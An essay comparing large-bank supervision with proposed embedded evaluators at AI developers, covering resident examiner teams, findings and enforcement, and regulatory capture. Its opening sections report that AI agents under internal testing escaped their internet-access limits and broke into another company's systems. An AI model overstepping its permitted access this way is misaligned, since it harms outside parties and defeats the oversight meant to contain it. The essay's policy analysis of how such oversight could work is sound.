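# Large-bank supervision as a precedent for embedded oversight of AI developers

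## Why banks are cited in the debate over inspecting AI developers

Bank supervision is oversight by government officials who can demand non-public information from a bank and use judgement in acting on it, rather than only enforcing fixed rules. Americans call these officials bank examiners. At the largest banks, some are resident examiners, who are assigned full-time to one bank and normally work on its premises. Peter Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe the practice as joint public and private management of financial risk, in which the government has to bear whatever risk remains.

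In 2026 this arrangement became a reference point in arguments about AI. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got round the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access comparable to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its AI models and training processes. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the step "has precedent in the banking industry". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar commitment soon afterwards.

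Governments took up the idea quickly. California's governor asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In the same month, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and he listed them among five principles for federal or other legislation on these companies. The banking comparison therefore now bears on what a law might require. The comparison is loose, because bank examiners are officials with statutory powers, while embedded evaluators are so far private parties working at a company's invitation.

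### What an inspector could see at an AI developer

Resident inspectors are most familiar from nuclear power. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants, with at least two at each. On an ordinary day, according to a 2022 NRC description, they visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch operators run the plant, look over parts of the site, and observe tests and repairs of important equipment. The NRC also lists "plant walkdowns", tours in which an inspector sees the condition of the equipment firsthand.

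An AI developer offers much less to look at. Its central activity is the training run, a computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model does better on the examples or tasks the developer gives it. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, often in a data centre far from the office. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. It then runs evaluations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explained the usual kind, in which researchers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or whether it behaves badly. Other evaluations examine the company's safety procedures.

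The developer may also use an AI model inside the company before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This internal deployment includes using AI models to write code and to help build their successors. Outside testers have seen little of it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which is itself seeking work as an embedded evaluator, argued that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on the procedures around an AI model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Testing the finished model cannot determine this, which is the main reason for wanting an evaluator inside the company.

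An inspector stationed at an AI developer's office would see little by watching people work. The model's weights are a file that looks the same whether the model is harmless or dangerous, the computers that run it may be in another state, and an engineer can start a training run from home. The inspector would have to rely on logs generated by the developer's own software.

That dependence on the company's records is the main reason to take the objection seriously. A nuclear inspector who reads in the logbook that operators have shut a valve can go and look at the valve, which is evidence that nobody at the plant wrote. An inspector at an AI developer compares one of the company's records with another. On this view, resident inspection suits reactors and factories, but copying it at an AI developer would look like oversight while providing little of it.

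The contrast with nuclear inspection can be overstated, because nuclear inspectors also spend much of their day on documents and conversation. The NRC's own list of their tasks includes reading logbooks, checking the paperwork on past problems, and asking employees whether they have safety concerns. But a nuclear inspector can also walk to a valve and see whether its condition matches what the records and employees say. An AI developer's office offers no comparable physical check. Touring the data centre would not provide one, since a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing.

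Such doubts have reached policymakers. Anton Leicht, who favours outside oversight of AI developers, wrote in September 2026 that policymakers often ask him what embedded evaluators would do. He describes a few people from an outside organisation who follow the company's internal messages, look through its logs, ask to talk to its executives and sit in its cafeteria, which is the only one of these activities that requires being on site.

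### The reply from banking

Banks are cited as a counterexample to the claim that resident inspection cannot work when risk is intangible, because most of their risk is also out of sight. A bank takes deposits, which customers can usually withdraw at short notice, and lends much of the money out for years. Large banks also keep a trading book, a portfolio of securities and other financial contracts held for trading. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose money.

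A hypothetical bank shows how thin the protection from capital can be. It has $100 billion in assets: $70 billion in loans, $20 billion in its trading book and $10 billion in cash. It funds these with $92 billion of deposits and other borrowing and $8 billion of capital. If the bank expects to lose 2% of its loans, or $1.4 billion, its capital easily covers the expected loss. But if the true figure is 12%, the bank loses $8.4 billion, which wipes out its capital and leaves creditors $0.4 billion short even if nothing else goes wrong.

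The expected 2% came from a bank model, a quantitative method that turns data into estimates a bank acts on, so the bank's safety depended on a number in a computer. Its loans are contracts and database entries, and the positions in its trading book are records of what it owns or owes. Visitors to a trading floor see people at screens, much as visitors to an AI developer do.

A bank's failure can harm many people besides its shareholders. Businesses may lose access to the money they need for wages, and the bank's lenders take losses. Depositors at other banks may panic and withdraw their money, which can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived, because it cannot call in long-term loans fast enough to pay everyone at once. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the US government protected all their deposits, including those above the normal insurance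 limit, to stop the panic from spreading. This harm to outsiders is a large part of the case for letting officials into banks. The Hugging Face break-in was a comparable case on a much smaller scale, in which a failure in OpenAI's testing harmed another company's systems.

The reply to the objection can now be set out in steps:

1. A large bank's main risks lie in contracts, data and bank models, which nobody can inspect by walking round the building.
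2. Examiners nevertheless work inside large banks, with access to records and staff.
3. If embedded oversight exists in an industry whose main risks are intangible, then intangible risk does not by itself rule out embedded oversight.
4. Therefore the intangible nature of an AI developer's risk does not by itself rule out embedded oversight of that developer.

Bank supervision is a valid counterexample to the claim that embedded oversight is impossible where risk is intangible, and the facts behind it are hard to dispute. A statute, 12 U.S.C. § 481, gives examiners access to national banks, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside the nuclear rules as a precedent for onsite evaluation. But the counterexample doesn't refute the claim that an embedded inspector would learn little, because examiners could work in banks for decades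 and learn little there too.

To show that embedded oversight of AI developers would be effective, and not just possible, the bank precedent needs two more premises. Examiners inside banks must find and correct problems that oversight from a distance would miss, and AI developers must resemble banks in whatever makes this work. Some advocates write as though both premises were settled. In an opinion piece, two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School called bank supervision "the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes this line and replies that Silvergate, Signature and First Republic all failed while under supervision, because of a mismatch between short-term borrowing and long-term lending that any competent overseer should have noticed.

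Those failures are evidence against any promise that supervision will work. They do not refute the reply's modest conclusion, because citing them presupposes that embedded oversight of banks exists. Nor do they show that supervision is useless, since three examples give no idea of how many failures examiners have prevented.

The word "intangible" tends to hide a further gap in the comparison, because something intangible can still be well understood. An opinion piece in American Banker describes a traditional credit model as taking defined inputs, applying a documented method and producing an estimate, so that a bank can check the model before using it. That description is too generous to some bank models, but AI developers would like to be able to check their models this way and mostly cannot. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI systems,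 told NPR that it is "very difficult" to draw conclusions from test results that hold much beyond the specific settings of the test. An evaluator could have a complete copy of the weights and still be unable to predict what the AI model will do in a new situation. The example of banks answers the complaint that there is nothing to see, but is much less useful against the complaint that nobody can yet interpret what they see.

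### Presence, access and dedication

Several writers have applied the idea of bank supervision to AI. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills traces supervision to the oversight of banks and defines it as the power to gather information and the discretion to act on it. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he reserves it for cases where no other form of regulation would work. Michael Bennett, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for what he calls "dedicated continuous supervision" and treats basing an inspector on site as only one possible feature of it.

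Bennett's point helps answer the objection because the phrase "resident inspector" combines physical presence, continuous access to information, and staff dedicated to one firm. An overseer can have any one of these without the others.

Continuous access means the overseer can reach records, systems and staff while work is going on, without waiting for an annual report or a product release. At an AI developer, this might cover the logs of AI agents working inside the company, or checkpoints from a training run still under way. The overseer does not have to be on site. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, with the kind of access a company gives its remote employees.

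Dedicated supervision means that the same people follow one firm long enough to learn how it works, which of its records are reliable and whom to ask about the rest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, lets an inspector stay at one plant for up to seven years. A team could gain similar knowledge of an AI developer while working off-site, provided that the developer kept answering its questions. Without this knowledge, even a team with generous access may collect many logs that it cannot interpret.

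Presence is the simplest of the three, and it can achieve little without the others. In the summer of 2026, staff from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the AI model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. These limits made being on site less useful, and six days is a short time to get to know a company.

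The contrast with the valve is therefore an argument about presence, and it leaves access and dedication largely unaffected. Even on presence, it is not decisive. Charnock and colleagues prefer onsite work, partly because evaluators pick up more of the context and can talk to staff at once, and partly for security. Weights and logs are easy to copy, and a developer can guard them more closely if evaluators examine them on its own machines. The blogger who attacked the Wharton proposal feared that officials would leak AI developers' software or lose it to foreign spies, and Wills concedes that supervisors' access could make them a target for hackers. Working in the developer's office is one way to address that worry, so the fact that inspectors are examining a file is itself a reason for them to be onsite.

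## Resident examination teams at the largest American banks

A large American banking group usually has two sets of examiners, because two agencies supervise it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which are federally chartered. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding company that owns the bank and any other businesses, such as a securities dealer. JPMorgan Chase, for example, has an OCC team for its national bank and a team from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for its parent company. To limit duplication, federal law requires the Federal Reserve to rely as far as possible on other agencies' examinations of the subsidiaries.

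*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed public account of this work. Its six authors all worked at the New York Fed and drew on the bank's internal records of staff hours and supervisory findings. The paper describes the system but does not judge whether it achieves its aims. Its figures stop in 2014, and today's teams may well be smaller. In October 2025 the Fed planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%, according to a newspaper report cited in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* by Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Fed governor.

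### Who is on a team

In 2014, each of the largest firms that the New York Fed supervised had a dedicated team with the equivalent of 12 full-time staff on average. Teams ranged from 8 to 21. Other departments lent each team about nine risk specialists (from 2 to 18), bringing the typical total to around 21 people. Citigroup and JPMorgan each employed more than 200,000 people at the time, so their examiners could check only a small fraction of the banks' activity. The Fed's strategy allows for this by leaving the bank responsible for finding and managing its own risks. Supervisors test whether the bank's processes for doing so are sound, and form their own view of its capital and its liquidity, which is its ability to pay what it owes on time.

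A senior supervisory officer leads the team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board, while a deputy runs the team from day to day. Financial analysts follow earnings, capital and liquidity, and talk mostly to the chief financial officer. Business line specialists learn how a particular business, such as trading or credit cards, makes money. Corporate function specialists cover governance, pay and plans for winding the company down, and track whether the bank has fixed past problems. Risk specialists each cover one kind of risk. The New York Fed's risk departments had the equivalent of 66 people on market risk and the risk that trading partners default, 55 on credit risk, and 27 on model risk, which is the potential for losses from bank models and decisions based on them.

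Before 2011, these specialists mostly moved from bank to bank, one project at a time. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed concluded that its examiners needed to understand how each bank's risks related to its strategy and profits, and began placing specialists with one team for long periods. The share of risk staff who spent at least two-thirds of their time on a single firm rose from under 5% to more than 30%. The Fed also limits how long anyone stays, partly to keep examiners from adopting the bank's point of view. Team members must rotate at least every five years, except in special circumstances, and team leaders at the largest firms have stayed about 2.3 years on average.

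The OCC's arrangement is similar. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech he gave as the agency's acting head, Michael Hsu (2024) described teams assigned to individual banks, each led by an examiner-in-charge. At large banks, the examiners-in-charge had an average of 29 years' experience at the OCC. Qualifying as a national bank examiner can take upwards of five years, and the tests include live exercises in which the agency's leaders play bankers and directors. Treasury OIG (2026), the Treasury's internal watchdog, put the OCC's staff at 3,138, of whom 66%, or about 2,070, were examiners. They cover all the banks the agency supervises, large and small.

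On 1 October 2025, the OCC (2025) divided its supervision staff into three groups by bank size: one for banks with more than $500 billion in assets and any bank with a foreign parent, one for banks with between $30 billion and $500 billion, and one for community banks. According to OBA's *OCC to divide supervisory functions by bank size* (2025), this reversed a decision the agency's previous leadership had made only months earlier to combine the departments for large and smaller banks. The OCC's announcement did not cover where examiners would work.

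The New York Fed's resident examination teams used to have their own offices inside the banks, and for a decade they spent about 90% of their working hours there. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 55%, because the New York Fed was moving the teams permanently into its own buildings. By then, examiners could access the banks' systems remotely, and their managers wanted them to share more information with one another and be more independent of the banks.

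There appears to be no public count of examiners who still have desks inside banks in 2026. Hsu mentioned in 2024 that people sometimes call the bank-specific teams "on-site teams", but the name is weak evidence of where they work. The largest banks have clearly had dedicated teams that follow them all year, whether or not those teams work on site. Banking is therefore a much stronger precedent for dedicated staff with continuous access than for physical residence.

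### From a monthly report to a finding

A Fed team starts each year by identifying the bank's main risks, and its leader then drafts a plan that schedules monitoring and examinations. A committee of officials from across the Fed sets the final priorities and discusses the plan with the team twice a year. The bank never sees the plan. It is supposed to leave time for surprises, although there is often more work than the staff can do.

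Suppose a credit specialist on one of these teams covers a bank with many loans on office buildings. The team can request any report or data the bank produces. It also routinely receives many reports, at intervals ranging from daily to quarterly, and can use the bank's internal reporting systems. Nobody can study all of this closely, so examiners look mainly for changes. They are particularly interested in reports written for senior managers and the board, which show what those people knew when they made a decision. In one monthly report, the specialist notices that late payments on office loans have doubled since the spring, while the bank's forecast of losses on those loans has not changed.

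She asks the bank's risk staff about it at their next regular meeting, and then asks the head of lending the same question. Examiners often question several people about the same thing, because conflicting answers can point to a problem. They also ask how managers reached their decisions. Eisenbach and colleagues give the example "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" The head of lending explains that the late payers are all about to refinance, while the risk staff admit that the forecast still uses last year's rents.

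The specialist can now begin what the Fed calls enhanced continuous monitoring, a project on one topic with few formal stages. She asks for data that the bank does not normally send and tests a few loans against the bank's own policies. Teams often prefer this to a formal examination because they can start sooner and change direction more easily.

If the problem needs more work, the team can open a target examination. The team writes to the bank to announce the examination and request information, and sets out its questions and tests in a memo. After testing, the examiners write up their conclusions, present them to the bank at a meeting, and send a formal report. Colleagues and managers review each stage, so the result does not depend on one specialist's opinion.

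A problem that one bank has with office loans may also exist at others. In a horizontal review, examiners look at one question at several banks at once, which can expose a bank whose assumptions are far more optimistic than the rest. Hsu argued that the 2008 crisis had shown the need for such reviews, because no single on-site team, however large, could cover a global bank. The OCC recently used the method to examine whether the nine largest national banks had denied services to customers because of the customers' views or lawful business activities. Its staff reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints, hundreds of individual decisions and about 420,000 pages of bank documents, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* (2026).

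In 2014, New York Fed staff who covered the largest firms spent about 60% of their time on routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks, 16% on horizontal programmes, 13% on examinations of single firms and 11% on enhanced monitoring. Eisenbach and colleagues do not separate time spent reading from time spent in meetings, but records play a part at every step. The specialist found the problem in a report and tested it with more data, and her meetings were largely about what explained a number in the bank's files.

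But some of those records come from outside the bank. A loan file may contain the borrower's audited accounts and an independent valuation of the building, and the other party to a trade keeps its own record of the deal. An examiner can compare these with what the bank claims, which partially substitutes for the physical check a nuclear inspector makes by walking to the valve. The comparison does not help much with the bank's forecast of losses, because there are no outside records of losses that have not happened yet.

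### What counts as a finding

Suppose the specialist works for the OCC and concludes that the bank's forecast is badly out of date. The usual next step is a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written finding of a problem that the bank must correct, short of a formal order. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention*, a manual for examiners dated 27 August 2026, sets the current test for issuing one. The bank's conduct must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be reasonably expected to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. An examiner can also issue an MRA for a substantive violation of banking law.

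The old rents alone would probably not be enough. The specialist would have to explain how the outdated forecast could do material harm, for example by leading the bank to hold too little capital against its office loans. She does not have to show that this is the most likely outcome, but she cannot rely on speculation about merely possible conditions. The threshold for material harm is lower at a large or complex bank than at a small one.

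An MRA follows a format the OCC calls the "Five Cs": the concern, its cause, its possible consequence, the corrective action the OCC expects, and the bank's commitment to carry it out. Each MRA covers one concern and records who at the bank will fix it and by when. Examiners must check that the fix works before they close the MRA.

If the evidence falls short, she can offer only a "supervisory observation". The bank has no duty to respond, and the examiner may not track whether it does. This limits what she can do about problems that examiners are best placed to catch early, such as sloppy controls that have not yet caused losses. In announcing the joint rule behind the new test, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, stressed that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of what the OCC (2026) called "policies, process, documentation,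 and other nonfinancial risks". The agencies want examiners and directors to focus on problems that could cause a bank to fail. But an examiner may then have to wait until a weak process becomes a financial threat before she can require anyone to fix it.

The Fed has its own categories of findings. When Eisenbach and colleagues wrote, it used "matters requiring attention" (MRAs) for problems that a bank should fix within a reasonable time, and "matters requiring immediate attention" for urgent or repeated ones. The New York Fed issued about 1,500 of these findings to the largest firms between January 2011 and November 2014, well over a hundred per firm. Findings closed as MRAs had been open for 1.4 years on average. About 710 findings of both kinds were still open at the end of the period, some for almost four years.

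Examiners also use the year's work to rate the firm. Under the system that Eisenbach and colleagues describe, the Fed rated holding companies from 1 (best) to 5. It has since adopted a different scale for the largest ones, with separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The OCC still rates banks from 1 to 5. A poor rating can restrict a firm, for instance by preventing it from merging with another or opening branches. Low ratings are fairly common in some areas. In August 2024, according to Hsu, the OCC rated a third of its large banks 3 or worse on information technology.

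### Legal powers and sanctions

A bank cannot refuse to cooperate with its examiners. Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, they have access to all of a national bank's affairs and may question its officers and agents under oath. Another statute, 12 U.S.C. § 1820(d), requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller banks. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 gives the Fed the power to demand information from holding companies.

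Examiners had access to banks long before they had proportionate sanctions. Tarullo writes that after its creation in 1863, the OCC could close a national bank that broke the rules, but closure was often far too severe for the offence and could deprive a town of credit. If a bank took foolish risks within the law, the OCC could press it to stop but had no legal remedy if it refused. In 1966 Congress gave the federal banking agencies power to order a bank to cease an "unsafe or unsound" practice and, in some cases, to remove its officials. It added fines in 1978. These powers, now in 12 U.S.C. § 1818, let examiners threaten sanctions stronger than a stern letter but less severe than closing the bank.

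The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), a companion to the manual on MRAs issued the same day, sets out the usual order in which the agency escalates.

| Step | Main grounds | Public? | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRA | Imprudent conduct that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to, or a substantive violation of banking law | No | The OCC may take enforcement action |
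| Memorandum of understanding | Failure to correct, in good time, an MRA about financial harm | Usually not | The OCC may seek a formal order |
| Cease-and-desist order, known as a consent order if the bank's board agrees to it | An unsafe or unsound practice, a substantive violation, or breach of an earlier order | Usually | Court enforcement and fines |
| Receivership, in which the government takes over the bank to wind it up | Several, including wilful violation of a cease-and-desist order or tangible equity capital of 2% or less | Yes | The owners have already lost control |

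The OCC can also require a bank to hold more capital, first through an informal action and then through a binding directive. It may skip steps when circumstances justify it, and it may move faster against large banks. But the grounds for an order are now stricter than those for an MRA. An MRA requires harm that "could reasonably be expected", while an unsafe or unsound practice requires harm that is "likely" or has already happened.

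An examiner may therefore have enough evidence to require a correction but too little to support an order if the bank fails to make it. Under the final rule, failing to fix an MRA is also not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). A bank that ignores its examiners may face a memorandum of understanding, which is an informal action, while the OCC gathers evidence for stronger action. A further OCC proposal would turn the agency's policy on which legal violations can support an MRA into a binding limit on the agency, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026). The Fed did not join the August rule.

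Regulators can order a bank to restrict its activities, and a firm that breaches a formal Fed action may have to stop growing or sell assets. From 2018 to 2025, the Fed capped the total assets of Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened accounts customers had not asked for. Fines can also be large. In October 2026, the Dodd Frank Update's *OCC* page reported penalties of $1.2 billion against Bank of America over failures in its controls against money laundering.

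Formal actions are a small part of what examiners do. Between 2011 and 2014, the New York Fed made about 1,500 findings and took about 20 formal actions against the largest firms. The low count of formal actions could mean that banks usually comply once an examiner has raised a problem, or that supervisors are slow to escalate.

### What the public does not see

Outsiders have little way to tell which explanation is right. MRAs, memorandums of understanding and most other informal actions are confidential supervisory information, which the agencies do not normally publish. Banks share their ratings with only a few of their own people. Most formal actions are public, but the public could see only about 1% of all the supervisory actions that the New York Fed took against the largest firms in those four years.

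There are good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a poor rating could start a bank run, and managers may speak more frankly if their answers will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But secrecy protects the supervisor as well as the bank. If an examiner misses a problem, or finds one and leaves it unresolved, the public usually learns of it only after the bank fails or the supervisor issues a public order.

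Even the rules for making findings were partly hidden from the public. The OCC did not publish its manual on matters requiring attention (MRAs) until August 2026 (OCC, 2026). Six months earlier, it had started reviewing its outstanding MRAs to see whether they fit its new focus on financial risk. That review became public when Bloomberg obtained a letter to bank chief executives (Bloomberg Law, *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks*, 2026).

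### What a desk inside the bank adds

Supervisors in the United Kingdom generally do not station staff at banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the largest banks, runs its teams from its own offices. The teams read a bank's reports, meet its managers regularly and visit to examine particular subjects. The authority can also require a bank to commission a report from an outside expert under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A team can get to know one bank over a long period without being based there, as the New York Fed's teams have also tried to do since leaving the banks' offices.

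Examiners used to need a desk at the bank for easy access to its computer systems and senior managers. Remote access has removed most of the first need, and video calls some of the second. The main remaining advantage of working on site is learning things that nobody has written down. An examiner in the building can ask a trader about an odd number the same afternoon, before the bank has prepared an answer. She may notice that a risk manager is no longer invited to important meetings, although his title on the organisation chart hasn't changed. She may hear which reports people trust and which they produce only because somebody once asked for them. That helps her decide which of the thousands of available records to request.

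Hsu compared supervision to investigative journalism and listed "a nose for b.s." among the skills it requires. An examiner can use that skill on a video call, but she has fewer chance encounters, and the people she meets have usually had time to prepare. It is hard to tell from the New York Fed's experience how much this matters, because Eisenbach and colleagues report the fall in on-site hours but not whether the teams found fewer problems, or found them later, after they moved off-site.

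## Whether working close to a bank helps or compromises its examiners

An examiner who works inside a bank hears things that appear in no report, but she also works alongside people whose work she may have to criticise. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of the firms it oversees. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a review of the OCC by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes several ways this can happen. Examiners rely on the bank for data and specialist knowledge, and may stop questioning what it tells them. After years of meetings with bankers, they may come to think like them, or avoid findings that would damage a good relationship. The hope of a future job at a bank may also influence them, and politicians may put pressure on the agency.

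Working inside a bank could make examiners more dependent on its bankers and fonder of them. It has less effect on the influence of job offers, which banks can also make to examiners who work elsewhere, and hardly any on political pressure. So evidence that a supervisor has been too soft on banks is not necessarily evidence against placing examiners inside them.

### Deference at the New York Fed

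After the New York Fed failed to foresee the 2008 crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why and gave him unlimited access, according to *Inside the New York Fed* (PropertyCasualty360, 2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation. Beim's confidential 2009 report described long meetings about threats to the financial system that rarely led to supervisory action, ProPublica reported. *Secret recordings reveal 'regulatory capture' at Goldman Sachs by NY Fed examiners* (Bernstein, 2015), by the reporter on the ProPublica story, adds that internal reports had found examiners afraid to contradict their bosses and often willing to water down their findings.

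The New York Fed's teams still worked mainly inside the banks in those years, so familiarity with bankers may well have contributed. But an examiner who softens a finding because she expects her manager to object will do so wherever she works. Beim's report is therefore better evidence about the New York Fed's hierarchy than about the effects of working inside banks.

In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, who seemed to be the kind of outspoken expert Beim had said it needed. She was a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks follow rules, and the New York Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs. Between November 2011 and May 2012 she secretly recorded about 46 hours of her work, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. The New York Fed fired her after seven months.

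ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life broadcast parts of the recordings in 2014. The programme's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* recounts that the Fed's most senior official stationed at Goldman called one of the bank's deals "legal but shady". A supervisor told Segarra how an examiner should talk and act to succeed at the Fed. Her superiors also told her she was too brusque and did not seek enough consensus.

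Segarra sued, claiming that her bosses had retaliated because she would not back down from a negative finding about Goldman. ProPublica reported that a judge dismissed the case because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under, without ruling on whether her account was true. In a statement quoted by PBS, the New York Fed said it had fired her "based entirely on performance grounds". According to ProPublica, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington announced a review of whether examiners' views were reaching senior officials before a Senate hearing on regulatory capture. At the hearing, Dudley told senators that supervision was stronger than ever.

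The recordings cover one examiner at one bank. Segarra was a party to the dispute and chose when to record, and journalists chose what to broadcast. Even so, the remark about the shady deal shows that the Fed's people at Goldman knew about the deal and had doubts about it. They had the information that a resident team is supposed to get. Segarra's complaint was about what they did with such information, and the pressure she described came from her colleagues at the Fed. Some of those colleagues were also stationed at Goldman, which may have made them more cautious, but it is impossible to tell from the recordings how much of their caution came from working there and how much from the Fed's own habits.

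### Missing records at the OCC

At the OCC, GAO instead asked whether the agency's rules would let anyone notice capture if it occurred. In March 2018, the OCC's large-bank group had about 720 examiners covering 20 banks with about $10.1 trillion in assets. GAO interviewed 69 of the group's staff and read the files of three examinations.

In two of the three cases, examiners had proposed matters requiring attention (MRAs) that did not appear in the final letter to the bank. The files did not explain why. OCC policy required teams to delete earlier drafts, and a file name showed that one final letter was the ninth version. Without the drafts or any notes of the discussion, nobody reviewing the case later could tell whether the examiners had dropped the findings for good reasons or as a favour to the bank.

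The OCC did not require minutes of most conversations with banks either. Of the 69 staff, 33 said their teams held a "pre-exit conference", where they previewed their findings to the bank before the formal closing meeting. Six said what they learned there could change the findings. The meeting lets the bank point out factual mistakes before they go into an official letter, but it also gives the bank a chance to talk examiners out of a correct finding. Some bankers had a personal reason to try, because they earned bonuses for avoiding supervisory actions.

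Bankers also sometimes bypassed the examiners and called senior OCC executives. Six of the staff said that some executives referred these calls back to the examiner-in-charge, while others preferred to deal with the bank themselves and might not tell the team. This route to capture doesn't depend on where examiners work, and if anything, the bank is trying to avoid a well-informed resident team.

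GAO made nine recommendations, including that the OCC keep drafts and record important conversations. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on three. Its officials regarded talking to banks as essential to understanding them and unrelated to capture. They left examiners to judge which papers were worth keeping, which is a weak defence when the question is whether somebody has influenced the examiners' judgement. Better records are feasible, since one regional Federal Reserve Bank already sent a note-taker to the meetings where examiners settled their findings.

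GAO found opportunities for capture, but three examinations are too few to show how often banks exploit them. The review also shows that capture would be hard to detect. When the OCC assessed its own risk of capture, it considered only the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated between banks.

### Measured effects of closer supervision

These accounts show that closeness might do harm, but not whether it does more harm than good. Economists have tried to measure how supervision affects banks' behaviour, and *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) describes its value as still "hotly debated". The main difficulty is that supervisors pay most attention to banks already in trouble. Simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would therefore make supervision look dangerous, much as counting only deaths makes hospitals look dangerous. Researchers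 need differences in supervision that do not arise from the banks' condition, according to the New York Fed's research blog (Liberty Street Economics, 2020).

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses the Federal Reserve's district boundaries to study how closer supervision affects banks. The Fed divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors in each give extra attention to its largest banks. A bank that ranks third in one district may be as big as a bank that ranks eighth in another. Using supervisors' time records, the researchers found that the top five banks in a district received 15% to 50% more hours than lower-ranked banks of similar size, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016). They matched top-ranked banks with similar banks further down the rankings.

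The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. These results are encouraging for supervision, though being the biggest bank in a district may affect a firm in ways that matching does not remove. The study tests the effect of how many hours supervisors spent on a bank, not where they spent them. It also provides little evidence about the very largest banks, because no bank the size of JPMorgan ranks low enough in its district to serve as a comparison.

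A more drastic change came in 1983 for thrifts, which are savings institutions that lend mainly for housing. The federal office that supervised them in Arkansas, Texas and neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas after a long campaign by politicians and businesses. Of its 48 supervision staff, 37 left rather than move, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Most of the other 11 were junior administrators, and two field agents had to cover almost 500 thrifts between them. A year later, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22% across all districts, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's slides, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*.

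The rules had not changed, so the episode isolates the effect of losing the people who enforced them. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the affected thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and their failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent. The region's oil economy was weakening at the time, which could explain some of the failures. But Kandrac and Schlusche also looked at commercial banks in the same area, which had other supervisors. They also reported that the extra risk-taking stopped after the government brought in examiners from other parts of the country about two years later.

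That is strong evidence that supervision matters when the alternative is almost none. The remedy also worked even though the people who supplied it were new to the thrifts and had little of the local knowledge that advocates of resident examiners value. But the experiment does not help much in deciding whether 20 people who already supervise a bank should have desks in its building.

Two studies of what happened when bank regulators closed local offices come closer to testing the effect of physical distance. The OCC had more than 60 field offices. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a post by one of the research teams, explains the trade-off. A local supervisor may learn more about a bank, but may also become lenient. If leniency were the larger effect, closing the local office should make banks more careful.

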